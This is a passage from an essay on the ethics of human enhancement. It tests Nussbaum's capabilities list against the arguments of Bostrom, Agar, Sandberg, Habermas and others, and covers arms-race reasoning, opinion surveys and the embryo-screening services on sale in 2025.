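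This answers what rights each side would have, but not whether posthumans would respect them, because the unenhanced would depend on the goodwill of people much more capable than themselves. Bostrom trusts law and social institutions to restrain the strong, as they often do now. But a posthuman minority might be strong enough to ignore everyone else, which no human being is now.

### Nussbaum's list beyond the human range

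Blackford's 2004 essay is the most direct attempt to use Nussbaum's theory in favour of enhancement. He agrees with her that a society should not be judged by whether its members are satisfied, because deprived people often learn to want little. He sets out her early list of capabilities and asks what a flourishing life would be for someone whose capabilities exceeded any human being's. Some passages in her work suggested to him that she might be hostile to enhancement, though he knew of none that addressed it directly. Her review of *From Chance to Choice*, which did address it, had appeared more than three years earlier.

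His main argument starts from Nussbaum's description of human beings as creatures between the beasts and the gods. He says people will remain between the two however much they improve themselves. They will still have limits to struggle against and will still flourish by using their capabilities, including the new ones, so they will need harder projects. He accepts her point about hunger and meals as a reason to avoid overcoming all our limits, but not as a reason to put up with ageing and disease.

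The argument is right about limits, but it does not show that the human list would still fit an enhanced person. A chimpanzee also falls between beetles and gods, and Nussbaum gives it a separate list. Finding out whether an enhanced person could flourish by the human list requires examining its items.

Life, health and thought are the easiest capabilities on Nussbaum's list to extend. Someone who stays well until 170 has more life and health without necessarily having less of any other capability. Sharper senses and a larger memory add to the capability for senses, imagination and thought, provided that education and freedom of expression expand to match. Relations with other species might also grow richer. Bostrom's imagined 170-year-old belongs to an organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals without disturbing their ecosystems.

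Bodily integrity and political participation have no higher level of this kind. Nobody can be more than completely safe from assault, and an enhanced citizen should still have one vote. Practical reason is a mixed case. A more intelligent person may plan her life better, but Nussbaum's main concern is that the plan should be her own, and a person of average intelligence can meet that standard.

A game is dull if it is too easy, so play needs a task that is hard for the players. The players need not have human limits. Agar argues that chess would lose its point if every player had a chip as powerful as Deep Blue, the computer that could evaluate 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. He may well be right about chess, but adults who get bored with noughts and crosses take up something harder, and Bostrom's posthumans do the same.

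Emotion is more difficult. Grief and gratitude are both on Nussbaum's list, and they presuppose that people can lose things and need one another. A long life would offer plenty of occasions for both. The danger is in changing the emotions themselves. Bostrom suggests that in differently constituted minds, "gradients of pleasure" might serve the functions that pleasure and pain serve in us. Such a mind would register a friend's death as a drop from great delight to slightly less, and it is doubtful that this would be grief. Bostrom's own story avoids the problem because its hero can still be upset and angry when there is good reason. But the gradients example shows that increasing emotional capacity in Bostrom's sense could reduce the capability Nussbaum lists.

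Bostrom's story includes a loss of attachment that he doesn't count. The hero used to spend weekends in the pub with old friends, talking about football. As his mind improves, he finds new friends with whom he can discuss things that now matter more to him. Bostrom presents this as progress, and for the hero it may be, but his old friends have lost him. Affiliation differs from health because one person cannot have it alone, and enhancing one person can weaken it for others. The same thing happens when somebody leaves a village for university, and few people would forbid that. But the effect on others means that an AI could not assess an enhancement by examining only the person who received it.

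Bostrom's three capacities are also only internal capabilities in Nussbaum's sense. He gets from these to combined capabilities by assuming a society of posthumans that suits its members about as well as ours suits us, with comparable opportunities. A lone posthuman, or one whose employer owned the patents on her brain, might be worse off by Nussbaum's list than an ordinary citizen.

### Agar's case for staying near the human range

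Blackford and Bostrom assume that people could go far beyond the human range while keeping most of what they value now. Agar denies this in two books, *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He calls an enhancement moderate if it raises an important ability to a level within or close to what is now possible for humans, and radical if it raises the ability far beyond that. Genes that gave an amateur the speed of an Olympic sprinter would be a moderate enhancement, while a body that could run a marathon in fifteen minutes would be a radical one.

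A fifteen-minute marathon is about eight times as good as a two-hour one by what Agar calls the objective ideal, which measures only how much a capacity has grown. Agar prefers the anthropocentric ideal, which uses human standards. He holds that some experiences have value for members of one species that they may not have for another. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, explains the idea with the example of spectators, who value feats within human limits because they can engage with them properly, which they cannot do with superhuman feats. Agar fears that ordinary scientists would likewise have to accept the conclusions of enhanced ones without understanding them, and so would lose much of the satisfaction of asking where humanity came from.

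He does not deny that radical enhancement would be useful, since much cleverer scientists would probably cure cancer sooner. But he argues that usefulness is only one kind of value, and that Kasparov's experience of developing his talent over many years has another kind, which a chip would destroy. Nussbaum's sprinter, who would gain nothing from a device that set her down at the finishing line, illustrates the same point.

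Agar's deeper argument is about what he calls transformative change, which alters people so much that they have good reason to value their experiences and achievements differently. His example is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but no longer feel love or ambition, yet they consider themselves much better off and urge others to join them. Their satisfaction does not show that the change was good for them. Agar concludes that we should judge radical enhancement by the values we have now, not by those we would have afterwards. He thinks that, by our present values, we would regret a change that made our old lives and achievements seem boring and hardly worth remembering.

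He also fears that sufficiently enhanced minds would have a higher moral status than ordinary people. Someone who can save only a person or a cat from a burning building should save the person. If "post-persons" stood above persons as persons stand above cats, everyone would have to save the post-person first, and post-persons might justifiably use ordinary people in medical experiments. Nussbaum's account of dignity rules out this higher status, because it gives full and equal dignity to anyone who qualifies, and extra ability does not add to it. Post-persons could still believe otherwise, and the way humans treat animals is evidence for Agar's concern about how they might behave.

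In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* finds many of Agar's predictions speculative. Agar expects people with very long lives to give up foreign travel and fast cars because they would have so much to lose. The reviewer points out that young people already risk many decades of life without much thought, and asks whether someone in the eighteenth century could have condemned computers on Agar's grounds, since computers extend human intellectual powers far beyond what was possible then.

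Agar's argument about achievement is stronger than his psychological claims, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. It gives anyone who loves an activity for its human difficulty a good reason to refuse an enhancement. The bookkeeper might be proud of carrying a hundred clients' affairs in her head and find that a tripled memory had turned that skill into a reflex. She might also want to learn Persian and read its poets before she dies. Human standards of value include both attitudes, and Agar needs to show that the first attitude should prevail.

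### Choosing to become someone with other values

Blackford (2021) makes this objection in *Destiny and Desire*. He doubts that people share enough values, beyond such things as security, love of kin and some sympathy for strangers, to make a common standard. Any richer set of shared values would probably include dissatisfaction with human limits, and he sees no evidence that it would include a wish to remain human. He also notes that Nussbaum has come to suspect that Bernard Williams's fear of boredom in an immortal life had more to do with Williams's temperament than with immortality.

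Blackford takes the problem of transformative choice, which the philosopher L. A. Paul described in *Transformative Experience* (2014), more seriously. You can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and they also change the preferences by which you judge them. Before having a child, for example, you have to decide whether to trust the preferences you have now or the ones you will have as a parent. Blackford replies to Agar that people make such choices all the time. They train as doctors, join the army or set out to learn about classical music, knowing that they will come to care about different things. These choices can be sensible because people's present values include some openness to change. Bostrom had made the same point using the examples of growing up and religious conversion.

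But Blackford does not think this removes the difficulty. Drawing on Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), he distinguishes aspiration from adventure. A medical student aspires to something definite, because she has met doctors and has some idea of how becoming one changes people. A young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure. The first person to undergo radical enhancement would also be on an adventure, and a dangerous one, because nobody with experience of it could advise her. Blackford therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with a chance to reassess after each. This answers Agar's film example fairly well. The victims of the body snatchers had no say and could not stop halfway, while the bookkeeper could add a little memory each year and stop if she or her husband disliked the result.

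Brennan turns the same idea into a programme that he calls weak transhumanism. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so a society could enhance itself moderately, treat the new range as normal, and then repeat the process. After enough generations its members would be radically enhanced by our standards, though no single person would have undergone a radical change. A child born late in the process might seem to face the whole change at once, so Brennan measures each person's baseline at the age of two or later and proposes making some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, so that they form part of the child's starting point.

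That solves the problem of rupture but moves the most important decisions from adults to parents, and Nussbaum doubts that parents are good judges of which abilities their children need. Agar would not be satisfied either, since he could say that people at the end of the process would still be unable to share what we value, and that going slowly only prevents anyone from feeling the loss. But the same is true of most of history. Few of us could enjoy the public executions that drew crowds in the eighteenth century, and nobody suggests that our ancestors should have prevented that change.

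### Better by whose standard?

Bostrom's critics also ask what he means by "good". The philosopher Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), argues that the case for posthumanity needs a standard of value that people share now and that will still apply to their altered descendants. He finds four possible standards in Bostrom's writings and rejects them all.

The simplest method is to compare a person's life with the other lives she might have had. Bostrom observes that a happy life of eighty years is better than a miserable one that ends at fifteen. Vaccari accepts that such comparisons sometimes work, but says they cannot be extended over generations, because each generation would choose enhancements for its own reasons. Nobody could predict the combined result, and he thinks we cannot have a reason to aim at an unknown outcome.

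Another possibility is that memory, intelligence and health are good in themselves. Vaccari objects that even if memory is good in itself, more memory is not necessarily better. He adds that a capacity does not guarantee a benefit, citing the example of Cynthia from *From Chance to Choice*. She has an unusual gift for understanding other people's feelings and could have been a kind social worker, but she uses it to sell nonexistent properties to retired people.

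Bostrom might appeal instead to values that most people share. Vaccari replies that a value's popularity does not prove it right, and that these values are less widespread than Bostrom supposes. He cites the bioethicist Ryuichi Ida, who attributes the cool reception of transhumanism in Japan and other Asian countries to their Buddhist and Confucian traditions.

The remaining standard, from the philosopher David Lewis, is roughly that something is valuable for you if you would value it once fully acquainted with it. Posthuman goods could then already be among our values, although we cannot yet appreciate them, much as Bach's Mass in B Minor might be among the values of a music lover who has never heard it. Agar compared Bostrom's confidence on this point to that of someone buying a house "sight unseen". He also imagined posthumans with a sharper sense of smell who enjoy the scent of dog excrement.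 If they would value it, Lewis's theory seems to make it a value of ours, which is absurd.

Vaccari concludes that posthumanity should carry no weight in the ethics of enhancement and that people should judge each proposal on its merits. His objections are convincing against a programme for redesigning the species. Bostrom has sometimes argued for something like that, for instance when he urges faster research because 150,000 people die every day without access to the technology. But his 2008 paper claims only that most people have some posthuman life open to them that could be good for them, which doesn't require a universal standard. If the bookkeeper wants to read Persian poetry and remember it, her own reasons are enough, whatever her great-grandchildren will value.

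Nussbaum's list is a more promising shared standard than any of the four, because she designed it for an overlapping consensus. It also avoids the problem of Cynthia, since Nussbaum promises people opportunities and never claimed that everyone would use them well. But the list covers only what everybody needs, so while it can show that a longer life without friends is no improvement, it can't show that a tripled memory makes a life better.

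### Enhancement without a species norm

In their chapter of *Enhancing Human Capacities* (2011), the Oxford philosophers Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane defined enhancement without reference to what is normal for a species. For them, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that increases her chances of leading a good life in her circumstances. They call this the welfarist definition, because it depends on welfare, or how well a person's life goes.

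The definition gives the same answer for Johnny and Billy, the two short boys whose cases Daniels treated differently. If growth hormone would improve their lives equally, it is as much an enhancement for one as for the other, whatever caused their shortness. The definition also removes the dividing line in the bookkeeper's therapy, since each stage counts as an enhancement if it helps her. Even reducing a capacity could be an enhancement, as when someone tormented by memories of a war would live better if the memories faded.

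On this account, whether something is an enhancement depends heavily on circumstances. A drug that kept people awake might enhance a night nurse and harm a retired man with little to do. Being short lowers a boy's chances of a good life more in a school where the others mock him, so the definition could support changing the boy where Nussbaum would want to change the school. Savulescu and his colleagues can reply that calling something an enhancement does not settle whether it is the best remedy. That reply would not remove Nussbaum's worry about parents who can alter their own child but not the classmates.

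The definition also requires an account of a good life, which it does not provide. If a good life is simply a pleasant one, a pill that removed grief might well be an enhancement. By Nussbaum's list, losing the capacity for grief would still be a loss, as it was for the woman who asked the AI to remove hers. If a good life is one in which people get what they want, whether a change is an enhancement depends on the patient. The bookkeeper could gain from a tripled memory, while a neighbour of the same age who would rather forget much of the past could be worse off with it.

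## Enhancement as each person's choice, 1974 to 2026

If a tripled memory could help the bookkeeper and harm her neighbour, it seems sensible to let each of them decide. The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a policy of this kind in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought biologists were treating genetic engineering as a problem of design, in which someone had to specify the best types of person and someone had to control the process. He proposed instead a "genetic supermarket" that would fill prospective parents' orders within certain moral limits. He liked that it involved "no centralized decision" about what human beings should become.

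By 1999 a market of sorts existed. Singer's *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket* describes advertisements in American university newspapers that year offering $50,000 for the eggs of an athletic woman at least five feet ten inches tall with excellent test scores. The website Ron's Angels listed models' eggs at minimum bids of $15,000 to $90,000, though Singer suspected that its owner mainly wanted to attract visitors to his pornography.

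### A right to change oneself

Nozick's customers are parents choosing for their children, while Anders Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2001) defends the right of adults to modify themselves as they wish. Sandberg derives this right from more familiar ones. People have different ideas of happiness, so a right to live and to seek happiness requires freedom to act. That freedom is worth little to people whose bodies others control, so they must also have a right to their own bodies. Anyone whose happiness requires a different body must then be free to change it, whether by dyeing their hair or changing their sex. Since thinking depends on the brain, Sandberg holds that freedom of thought also covers changes to the brain.

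The weakest step in Sandberg's argument is the one from a right to one's body to a right to modify it. A homeowner may keep strangers out but not be free to rebuild the house as she likes, because the neighbours have some say in the result. Sandberg has to assume that nobody has a comparable say in other people's bodies.

The right is negative, so it obliges others only not to interfere. If Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to help him get it. The right also covers refusing to change, which he thinks may be the best reason for accepting it. He imagines a health official who notices that supporting disabled people is expensive and that new treatments could cure them. Some would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives around their disability and would see the offer as an attack on their dignity. A ban on forced treatment would not protect them, because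 the official could still call them irresponsible for wasting public money. Sandberg therefore wants a right to have a different body, along with the tolerance needed to make that right work. He adds that a government's mistake about bodies harms everyone, whereas an individual's mistake mostly harms that individual.

In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg discusses people who have already used this freedom. Todd Huffman had a magnet implanted in a fingertip and found that he could feel the fields around motors and live cables. Sandberg calls this an extension because it adds a new ability rather than strengthening an old one. Extensions go beyond the species-typical range much more easily than enhancements do, since humans have no typical range for sensing magnetic fields.

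The chapter also discusses limits to this right. A right based on autonomy cannot cover changes that destroy autonomy, and one based on people's interests does not cover becoming permanently less intelligent, which would go against nearly anybody's interests. Following the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, Sandberg mentions interests such as life, health, bodily integrity, play and friendship, which overlap with Nussbaum's list. A libertarian right to do as one likes with one's body therefore has limits much like hers if it exists to protect autonomy or interests.

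The New Atlantis describes morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its logical extreme. Even if that is true, an opponent still has to say which choices to prevent and why.

### How far Nussbaum's theory supports it

Nussbaum would oppose the health official as firmly as Sandberg does, because practical reason is on her list and she leaves the use of every capability to the person who has it. She could also object to his campaign of blame as an attack on the social conditions for self-respect.

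Nussbaum's theory protects the bookkeeper's freedom to refuse enhancement more firmly than her freedom to accept it. Turning one's skin green would rank with riding a motorcycle without a helmet, which is not an entitlement. A tripled memory is not an entitlement either, though it matters much more to the bookkeeper.

Nussbaum also asks for more than non-interference for the ten items on her list, whereas Sandberg leaves help to compassion. This difference would matter a great deal if a superintelligence were the only supplier of enhancement, because it could respect everyone's negative right while refusing every request, which would leave people in the same position as a ban.

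Sandberg ends his 2001 talk by claiming that morphological freedom would express what is "truly human even further". By Nussbaum's standard for "truly human", a change the bookkeeper made after thinking about it and talking to her husband would qualify, but one she made because her firm had begun to replace people who declined would be much more doubtful.

### Children, who cannot choose

Sandberg restricts his argument to informed, consenting adults, but the supermarket's customers are parents choosing for children who cannot consent. Before he wrote against radical enhancement, Nicholas Agar defended parental choice as "liberal eugenics". Eugenics is the attempt to improve human heredity, and its twentieth-century programmes used compulsion, including sterilisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the liberal version as based on parents' free choice, a plurality of values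 and up-to-date science. The state would take no view on which traits are best.

According to *Liberalism and Eugenics*, Agar would let parents make only changes that benefit a child whatever way of life the child adopts. That seems to allow resistance to disease and perhaps a better memory, but not a build that suits only a jockey. Blackford reports that Agar also opposed selecting a child's sexuality, because of its possible effect on the social position of homosexuals rather than any harm to the child. The review of *Liberal Eugenics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes that Agar cared less about enhancement than about reproductive freedom.

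The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the best-known objection in *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in English in 2003. He argued that children can dispute the way their parents raised them and reject it as adults, but cannot do the same with a genetic programme. A young woman who learned that her parents had designed her for mathematics might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, even if she liked mathematics. Her relation to her designers would also be unequal, because she could never do to them what they had done to her. Habermas thought that morality depends on our understanding of ourselves as free and equal beings, and that designing children would damage this understanding. He allowed the prevention of serious disease, since parents can reasonably presume that the child would have agreed to it.

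Bostrom replied in his 2005 paper on posthuman dignity that a woman whose parents chose her genes has as much choice about her life as she would have had if chance had determined them. She may have more, because health, intelligence and self-control open more paths than they close. If some people did feel oppressed by knowing their origins, he would weigh that risk against the risks of an unmodified genome, which can be grave. In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, he had already favoured modifications that "open more possibilities than they close" and help people to choose wisely afterwards.

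In *Liberal Eugenics & Human Nature*, Fenton argues that Habermas's objection depends on a clear line between the natural and the manufactured, and that because of medicine we can no longer take that line for granted.

Bostrom's argument is more convincing for general abilities. Children don't consent to the genes they get by chance either, and it is hard to see how a good memory would tie a child to her parents' plans. Habermas's objection is stronger against specialised talents, especially when parents expect something in return, and Agar's limit would rule out many of those talents. Some of the dispute would be less urgent if an AI could enhance adults as well as embryos. If an AI can triple the memory of an adult with dementia, parents have no reason to decide on enhancement before birth. They could prevent disease and leave enhancement until their child was old enough to choose.

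Singer argues that if it would be child abuse to inflict a condition on a newborn, parents may at least take steps to avoid having a child with it. His example is a deaf couple who have a surgeon destroy their daughter's hearing so that she can belong to their community. He thinks this would be abuse, and that parents may therefore act to prevent deafness. The principle does not cover enhancement, because parents who leave their child with an ordinary memory inflict nothing on her.

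### The duty to have the best child

Some defenders of parental choice also believe that parents have a moral obligation to enhance their children. In *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, Sparrow (2011) examines two of them, Julian Savulescu and the British philosopher John Harris, who want the law to leave parents free to choose. Sparrow argues that the obligation undermines this freedom.

His case begins with embryo selection, which determines who will exist rather than improving an existing person. A different embryo would have become a different person, so a child born with lesser gifts cannot complain that her parents made her worse off. Harris and Savulescu can still say that the parents did wrong, because they judge acts by how much welfare results. But if welfare is the measure, one set of genes will nearly always be best in any given environment. Every couple in that environment should then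 want the same sort of child, or even use the same embryo, if a fertility clinic can supply a good one.

Prejudice also affects which child will have the best prospects. A sexist society favours boys, and a racist one favours children with the dominant group's colouring. Savulescu answers that injustice calls for social remedies, not genetic ones. Sparrow replies that anyone who gives up a child's advantages for a social goal has returned to the old eugenics. This seems too quick, because parents who refuse to lighten their child's skin are declining to cooperate with racists, not carrying out a plan for the population's genetic makeup.

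Sparrow is more convincing about what happens to people who decline enhancement. If failing to enhance is wrong, friends and neighbours have reason to say so, and citizens have reason to campaign for better babies. Governments can advertise and offer rewards without coercing anyone. Coercion may follow where one family's choice affects another's. Suppose a gene gives partial resistance to a dangerous infection, and most children must carry it to prevent an epidemic. Parents who refuse the gene put other people's children at risk, much as parents who refuse a vaccine do.

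Agar can avoid the argument about a single best child because he does not rank ways of life, but the problem of social pressure is harder for him to avoid. *Human Enhancement for Whom?* argues more generally that parents, the child and the rest of the world all have legitimate interests in these decisions, and that these interests may conflict. Nussbaum's doubts about parents as judges concern the same conflict.

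### People who cannot afford to choose

Singer worries most that rich parents, who already give their children great advantages, could use the genetic supermarket to buy them better genes as well. Those children would grow up healthier, cleverer and richer, and would buy still better genes for their own children.

Sandberg expects the problem to shrink because the cost of most technologies falls steeply compared with wages, and new technologies spread faster than one generation replaces another. That is a good answer for a single product, such as a vaccine, but a weaker one for a series of products. If a better memory treatment came out every few years, the rich could always be a version ahead, and their higher earnings would help pay for the next one.

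In Amartya Sen's version of the capabilities approach, a falling price may not give everyone more freedom, because having more options on offer is different from being able to use them. If a town gains several clinics, a family that cannot pay for any of them gains no freedom. Likewise, a market in enhancement adds nothing to the freedom of people who cannot buy, and it may reduce their freedom if enhanced workers or machines take the jobs that gave them an income and some influence. Transhumanists and Sen both praise freedom, but Sen means a real power to live in a way one values, and he expects public policy to secure it. Policies in this spirit might include income support, retraining and a say for poorer citizens in which technologies get public money.

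Sen's argument is strong on access but gives little help with priorities, because he declines to fix a list of the capabilities that matter most. Nussbaum's list is better for setting priorities, since under it public money would go to people below a threshold before any was spent on enhancements such as a magnetic sense.

Singer discusses a more specific remedy, a public lottery proposed by Maxwell Mehlman and Jeffrey Botkin. Every adult would receive one free ticket, and winners would get the package of genetic services that the rich buy for themselves. A tax on private enhancement would pay for the prizes. Singer would prefer to provide the services to everyone, and concedes that state promotion of enhancement is a surprising conclusion for someone who started from Nozick's footnote. *Embracing Change with All Four Arms* also relies on a liberal democratic state, and argues that regulation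 can deal with unequal access and with bad decisions by parents. If an AI made enhancement nearly free, the lottery would be unnecessary.

### When everyone else is doing it

Equal access would not remove the pressure to enhance. Some goods are positional, meaning their value to an owner depends on others having less of them. Singer contrasts height with longevity, which is good for a child even if everyone else lives longer too. Being six feet three brings no advantage where the average is six feet six, so parents who choose to have tall children could start a race that uses more food and materials every year and leaves nobody better off.

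Here is an example of such a race, with invented figures. Two equally good candidates want a job worth 10 to each. An enhancement costs 3 and guarantees that an enhanced candidate beats an unenhanced one. If both or neither are enhanced, each has half a chance of getting the job.

| One candidate's expected result | Rival does not enhance | Rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| She does not enhance | 5 | 0 |
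| She enhances | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

If her rival doesn't enhance, she does better by enhancing, because she gets 7 instead of 5. If he does, she still does better by enhancing, because she gets 2 instead of 0. He reasons the same way, so both freely and sensibly choose to enhance. Each ends up with 2, though each would have got 5 if neither had enhanced.

The result changes if the enhancement also gives each of them a benefit, *b*, that doesn't depend on rank. When both enhance, each gets 2 + *b*, which is more than 5 only if *b* is more than 3, the cost of the treatment. If *b* is 4, perhaps because a better memory lets them learn Persian, each gets 6 and is better off than if the enhancement had never been invented. If *b* is 1, each gets 3 and is worse off.

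Lowering the price does not always help the candidates. Suppose an AI provides the treatment free, but it has a side effect that each candidate counts as a loss of 4. Against an unenhanced rival, a candidate gets 6 if she enhances and 5 if she doesn't. Against an enhanced rival, she gets 1 if she enhances and 0 if she doesn't. Both therefore enhance, and each ends up with 1. If the treatment had also cost 3, neither would have accepted the side effect, and each would have ended up with 5.

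The illustration also shows that reducing inequality can make the problem of pressure worse. If only Katherine can pay, the results are 7 for her and 0 for Bill. If a subsidy funded by Bill's own taxes let him buy the treatment too, without making it cheaper to produce, the results would be 2 and 2. That is fairer, but the total falls from 7 to 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the International Olympic Committee made a similar choice at the Sydney Games when it supplied a new type of fast swimsuit to every team, so the suit gave no swimmer an advantage over the others.

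The example of two candidates and one job leaves out a good deal. The employer's customers may gain from better work, and a cleverer population may cure more diseases, so these benefits to others could justify the competition to enhance even if the candidates regret it. An enhanced candidate may also sometimes lose, which would weaken the incentive to enhance. But this pattern can arise even if nobody is greedy or badly informed.

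Several policies could stop the race. With a tax of more than 2, the treatment would not be worth buying for rank alone. A smaller gap between winning and losing would also work. If the job were worth less than 6, half its value would be less than the treatment's cost of 3, and neither candidate would enhance. Limiting inequalities of income and leaving abilities alone, as Daniels prefers, would therefore reduce the pressure to enhance. A ban is harder to enforce. Singer points out that an official panel would have to decide what counts as a defect, and that a poor country might sell enhancements to foreigners. Governments might also hesitate to hold back their own citizens in a competitive world economy. Bostrom's distinction between modifications would let governments tax purely positional ones and spare those that make people healthier.

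Sparrow fears the outcome in the table more than he fears religious opponents of enhancement. He expects that parents "will eventually have no choice", because children without enhancements will be unable to compete. On Nussbaum's account, a person who can refuse only by giving up her livelihood hardly has the combined capability to refuse, and her list also includes paid work on equal terms. A government that wanted to keep enhancement optional would have to protect people who declined it from force and also make sure they could still find decent work.

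### What people say they want

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked about this twice. In March 2016 it surveyed 4,726 American adults. When asked about a brain chip that improved their concentration and handling of information, 32 per cent said they would want it and 66 per cent said they would not. When asked about gene editing to give their baby a much lower risk of serious disease, 48 per cent said they would want it and 50 per cent said they would not.

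Pew asked 10,260 adults somewhat differently worded questions in November 2021. Twenty per cent wanted a chip for faster and more accurate thinking and 78 per cent did not. Only 13 per cent thought its widespread use would be good for society, and 56 per cent thought it would be bad. Views of gene editing for a baby's health were still evenly divided, with 48 per cent wanting it and 49 per cent not. About six in ten said the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

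In the 2021 survey, 60 per cent of respondents also thought that most people would feel pressured to get a chip if chips became widespread, and 73 per cent thought that most parents would feel pressured to use gene editing if it did. These are guesses about products that nobody could buy, and the gene-editing question was about disease in babies, which many people would count as treatment. What people say they would choose before a technology arrives is also weak evidence of what they would do after their colleagues had adopted it. In the illustration above, both candidates could truthfully tell a pollster that they would rather nobody enhanced.

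Surveys about embryo screening covered choices closer to a real purchase. In *Public Views on Polygenic Screening of Embryos*, Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked more than 6,800 Americans about services that would slightly raise a child's chance of attending a leading college. Of the respondents, 68 per cent were more likely than not to use a test-preparation course, 38 per cent to screen their embryos if they were already having fertility treatment, and 28 per cent to use gene editing. Furrer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,627 adults, of whom 77 per cent approved of screening embryos for physical disease but only 36 per cent for traits such as intelligence.

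### What was on sale in 2025 and 2026

Nucleus Genomics, an American firm, launched a service in June 2025 that let fertility patients compare embryos by their predicted disease risks and IQ, for about $6,000. Herasight launched the following month and charged up to $50,000. Both rely on polygenic scores, which add up the tiny statistical effects of many genetic variants. Parents choose among embryos they already have, so neither service alters any genes.

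The evidence that selecting embryos by genetic score has a large effect is weak. Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculated that choosing the embryo with the highest score would gain about 2.5 IQ points over an average embryo, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. They also checked the method in 28 large families with grown children, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. Predictions have improved since, and companies claim larger gains, but they calculate those gains from adults' genes and have not measured them in children who were selected as embryos. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in 2024 that this kind of screening was not yet appropriate for clinical use.

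Brain implants had stronger evidence behind them, but for restoring lost abilities. By September 2025, Elon Musk's company Neuralink said that twelve people with severe paralysis had received its device, which lets them control a computer by thinking about movement. That is a major gain for someone who cannot move a hand, but it is not evidence that a chip would improve a healthy memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the American military research agency DARPA announced a programme in 2016 that aimed to take learning "beyond normal levels", but the announcement is not evidence that anyone has done so.

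Drugs are the easiest enhancement to try, and the results are modest. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Smart?*, gave 40 healthy volunteers common stimulants or a placebo and set them problems such as choosing the most valuable items that would fit in a knapsack. On the drugs, they worked longer and made more moves but chose less well.

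## Whether enhancement would change the list, 2008 to 2026

The products on sale in 2026 did too little to change what counts as a normal human life. If treatments worked much better and most people took them, the average memory and lifespan would change, and anyone who declined them would live among people quite unlike those Nussbaum had in mind. That could affect the list in three ways. The items might change, if people gained or lost abilities important enough to add or delete. The threshold levels might change while the ten headings stayed the same. The overlapping consensus that justifies both might also shift, if enhancement altered what people value. Schooling shows that one of these can change without the others, because societies now require far more of it than they did in 1800 and nobody has had to rewrite the heading.

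### If people had wings

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that the items on the list are unstable in a 2011 paper, which Goldin names as a forerunner of his own. Coeckelbergh begins with an assumption he finds in both Sen and Nussbaum, that technology is a means and capabilities are the ends. On this view, a phone matters less as a possession than for what its owner can do with it, such as keep up with her friends. This explains why handing out computers doesn't close the gap between people who benefit from the internet and people who don't, many of whom lack the skills. But the view treats friendship as unchanged by the technology people use to pursue it.

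Coeckelbergh denies this. Letters, telephones and social network sites let people have more friends, further away, and contact them more often, which changed what it means to have friends. Writing likewise changed what it means to remember and think. He draws on the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner, who held that human beings are artificial by nature. If Plessner was right, there was never a purely human way of thinking or keeping company for tools to serve.

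If technology gave people wings, flying would begin as an extra. Once everyone flew, people might regard it as part of the capability to move about freely, and removing someone's wings would violate an entitlement. Someone born without wings might even seem to lack bodily integrity. Coeckelbergh concludes that no fixed line separates the central capabilities from more specific ones, such as playing the violin. He also thinks the example shows that development brings people closer to a fixed level, whereas enhancement moves the level and may add or erase capabilities.

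Coeckelbergh thinks we should ask how to change human beings rather than whether to, since people have always changed their capabilities by changing their tools. He says that before judging a technology we have to find out which capabilities it would alter, in what setting, and what people would be able to do afterwards. He adds that nobody can do this from the outside, because earlier technologies helped to form the ideas of health or friendship that people use to judge new ones. He therefore recommends slow interpretation and discussion, and distrusts measurement against a fixed list.

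It doesn't follow from "we have always changed" that "the question is only how." Writing transformed memory over thousands of years, and no one could have put that change to a vote. A superintelligence could offer everybody wings all at once, and people could say no. People can't refuse all change, but they could still refuse this one. Coeckelbergh's point about standards is stronger, and in this case more worrying. If people judge a technology by ideas that technology has shaped, an AI that supplied most of a society's technology would strongly influence the ideas by which people judged its work.

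### Open-ended and abstract

Nussbaum could reply that she regards the list as open to revision and keeps its items abstract so that each society can specify them in its own way. "Being able to move freely from place to place" covers movement by legs, wheelchair or wings. If people acquired wings, the item would stay the same and only its specification would change.

Coeckelbergh thinks these passages take Nussbaum partway towards his own view. But he objects that she also calls the list freestanding, meaning that it relies on no religious or metaphysical doctrine, because he doubts that anyone can interpret health or affiliation without drawing on such doctrines. His objection seems right about how each capability is specified but not about the headings. A Catholic and an atheist may disagree about what reproductive health includes and still agree that health belongs on the list.

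The list's item on thought already depends on technology, since it calls for an education that includes "literacy and basic mathematical and scientific training". For most of human history writing did not exist, and for long after its invention few people could read. Today a woman who cannot read falls below the threshold. Literacy has become part of a central capability in just the way Coeckelbergh imagines for flight. But the heading it falls under, using the senses, imagining and thinking, would have made sense to people who lived before writing.

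An enhancement that created a new need would be a harder test for the list. If people could read one another's minds, they would need protection for their private thoughts. The tenth item partly covers this, since it includes freedom from unwarranted search and seizure, which a court could extend from houses to thoughts. Deletion is more likely where an enhancement removes the need behind an entitlement. People who no longer ate would have no use for the entitlement to adequate nourishment, although a government would have to keep it for anyone who still ate.

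So far the items have changed for reasons unrelated to technology, as when Nussbaum dropped separateness and added political rights and property. Her method allows for further revision. In the 2008 essay she says that we should apply existing principles to a new case in bioethics and also ask whether the case gives us reason to doubt them. If people revised the list after living with enhancement, and had reasons for their revisions, it would therefore still be the same kind of list as hers.

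### A human life of normal length

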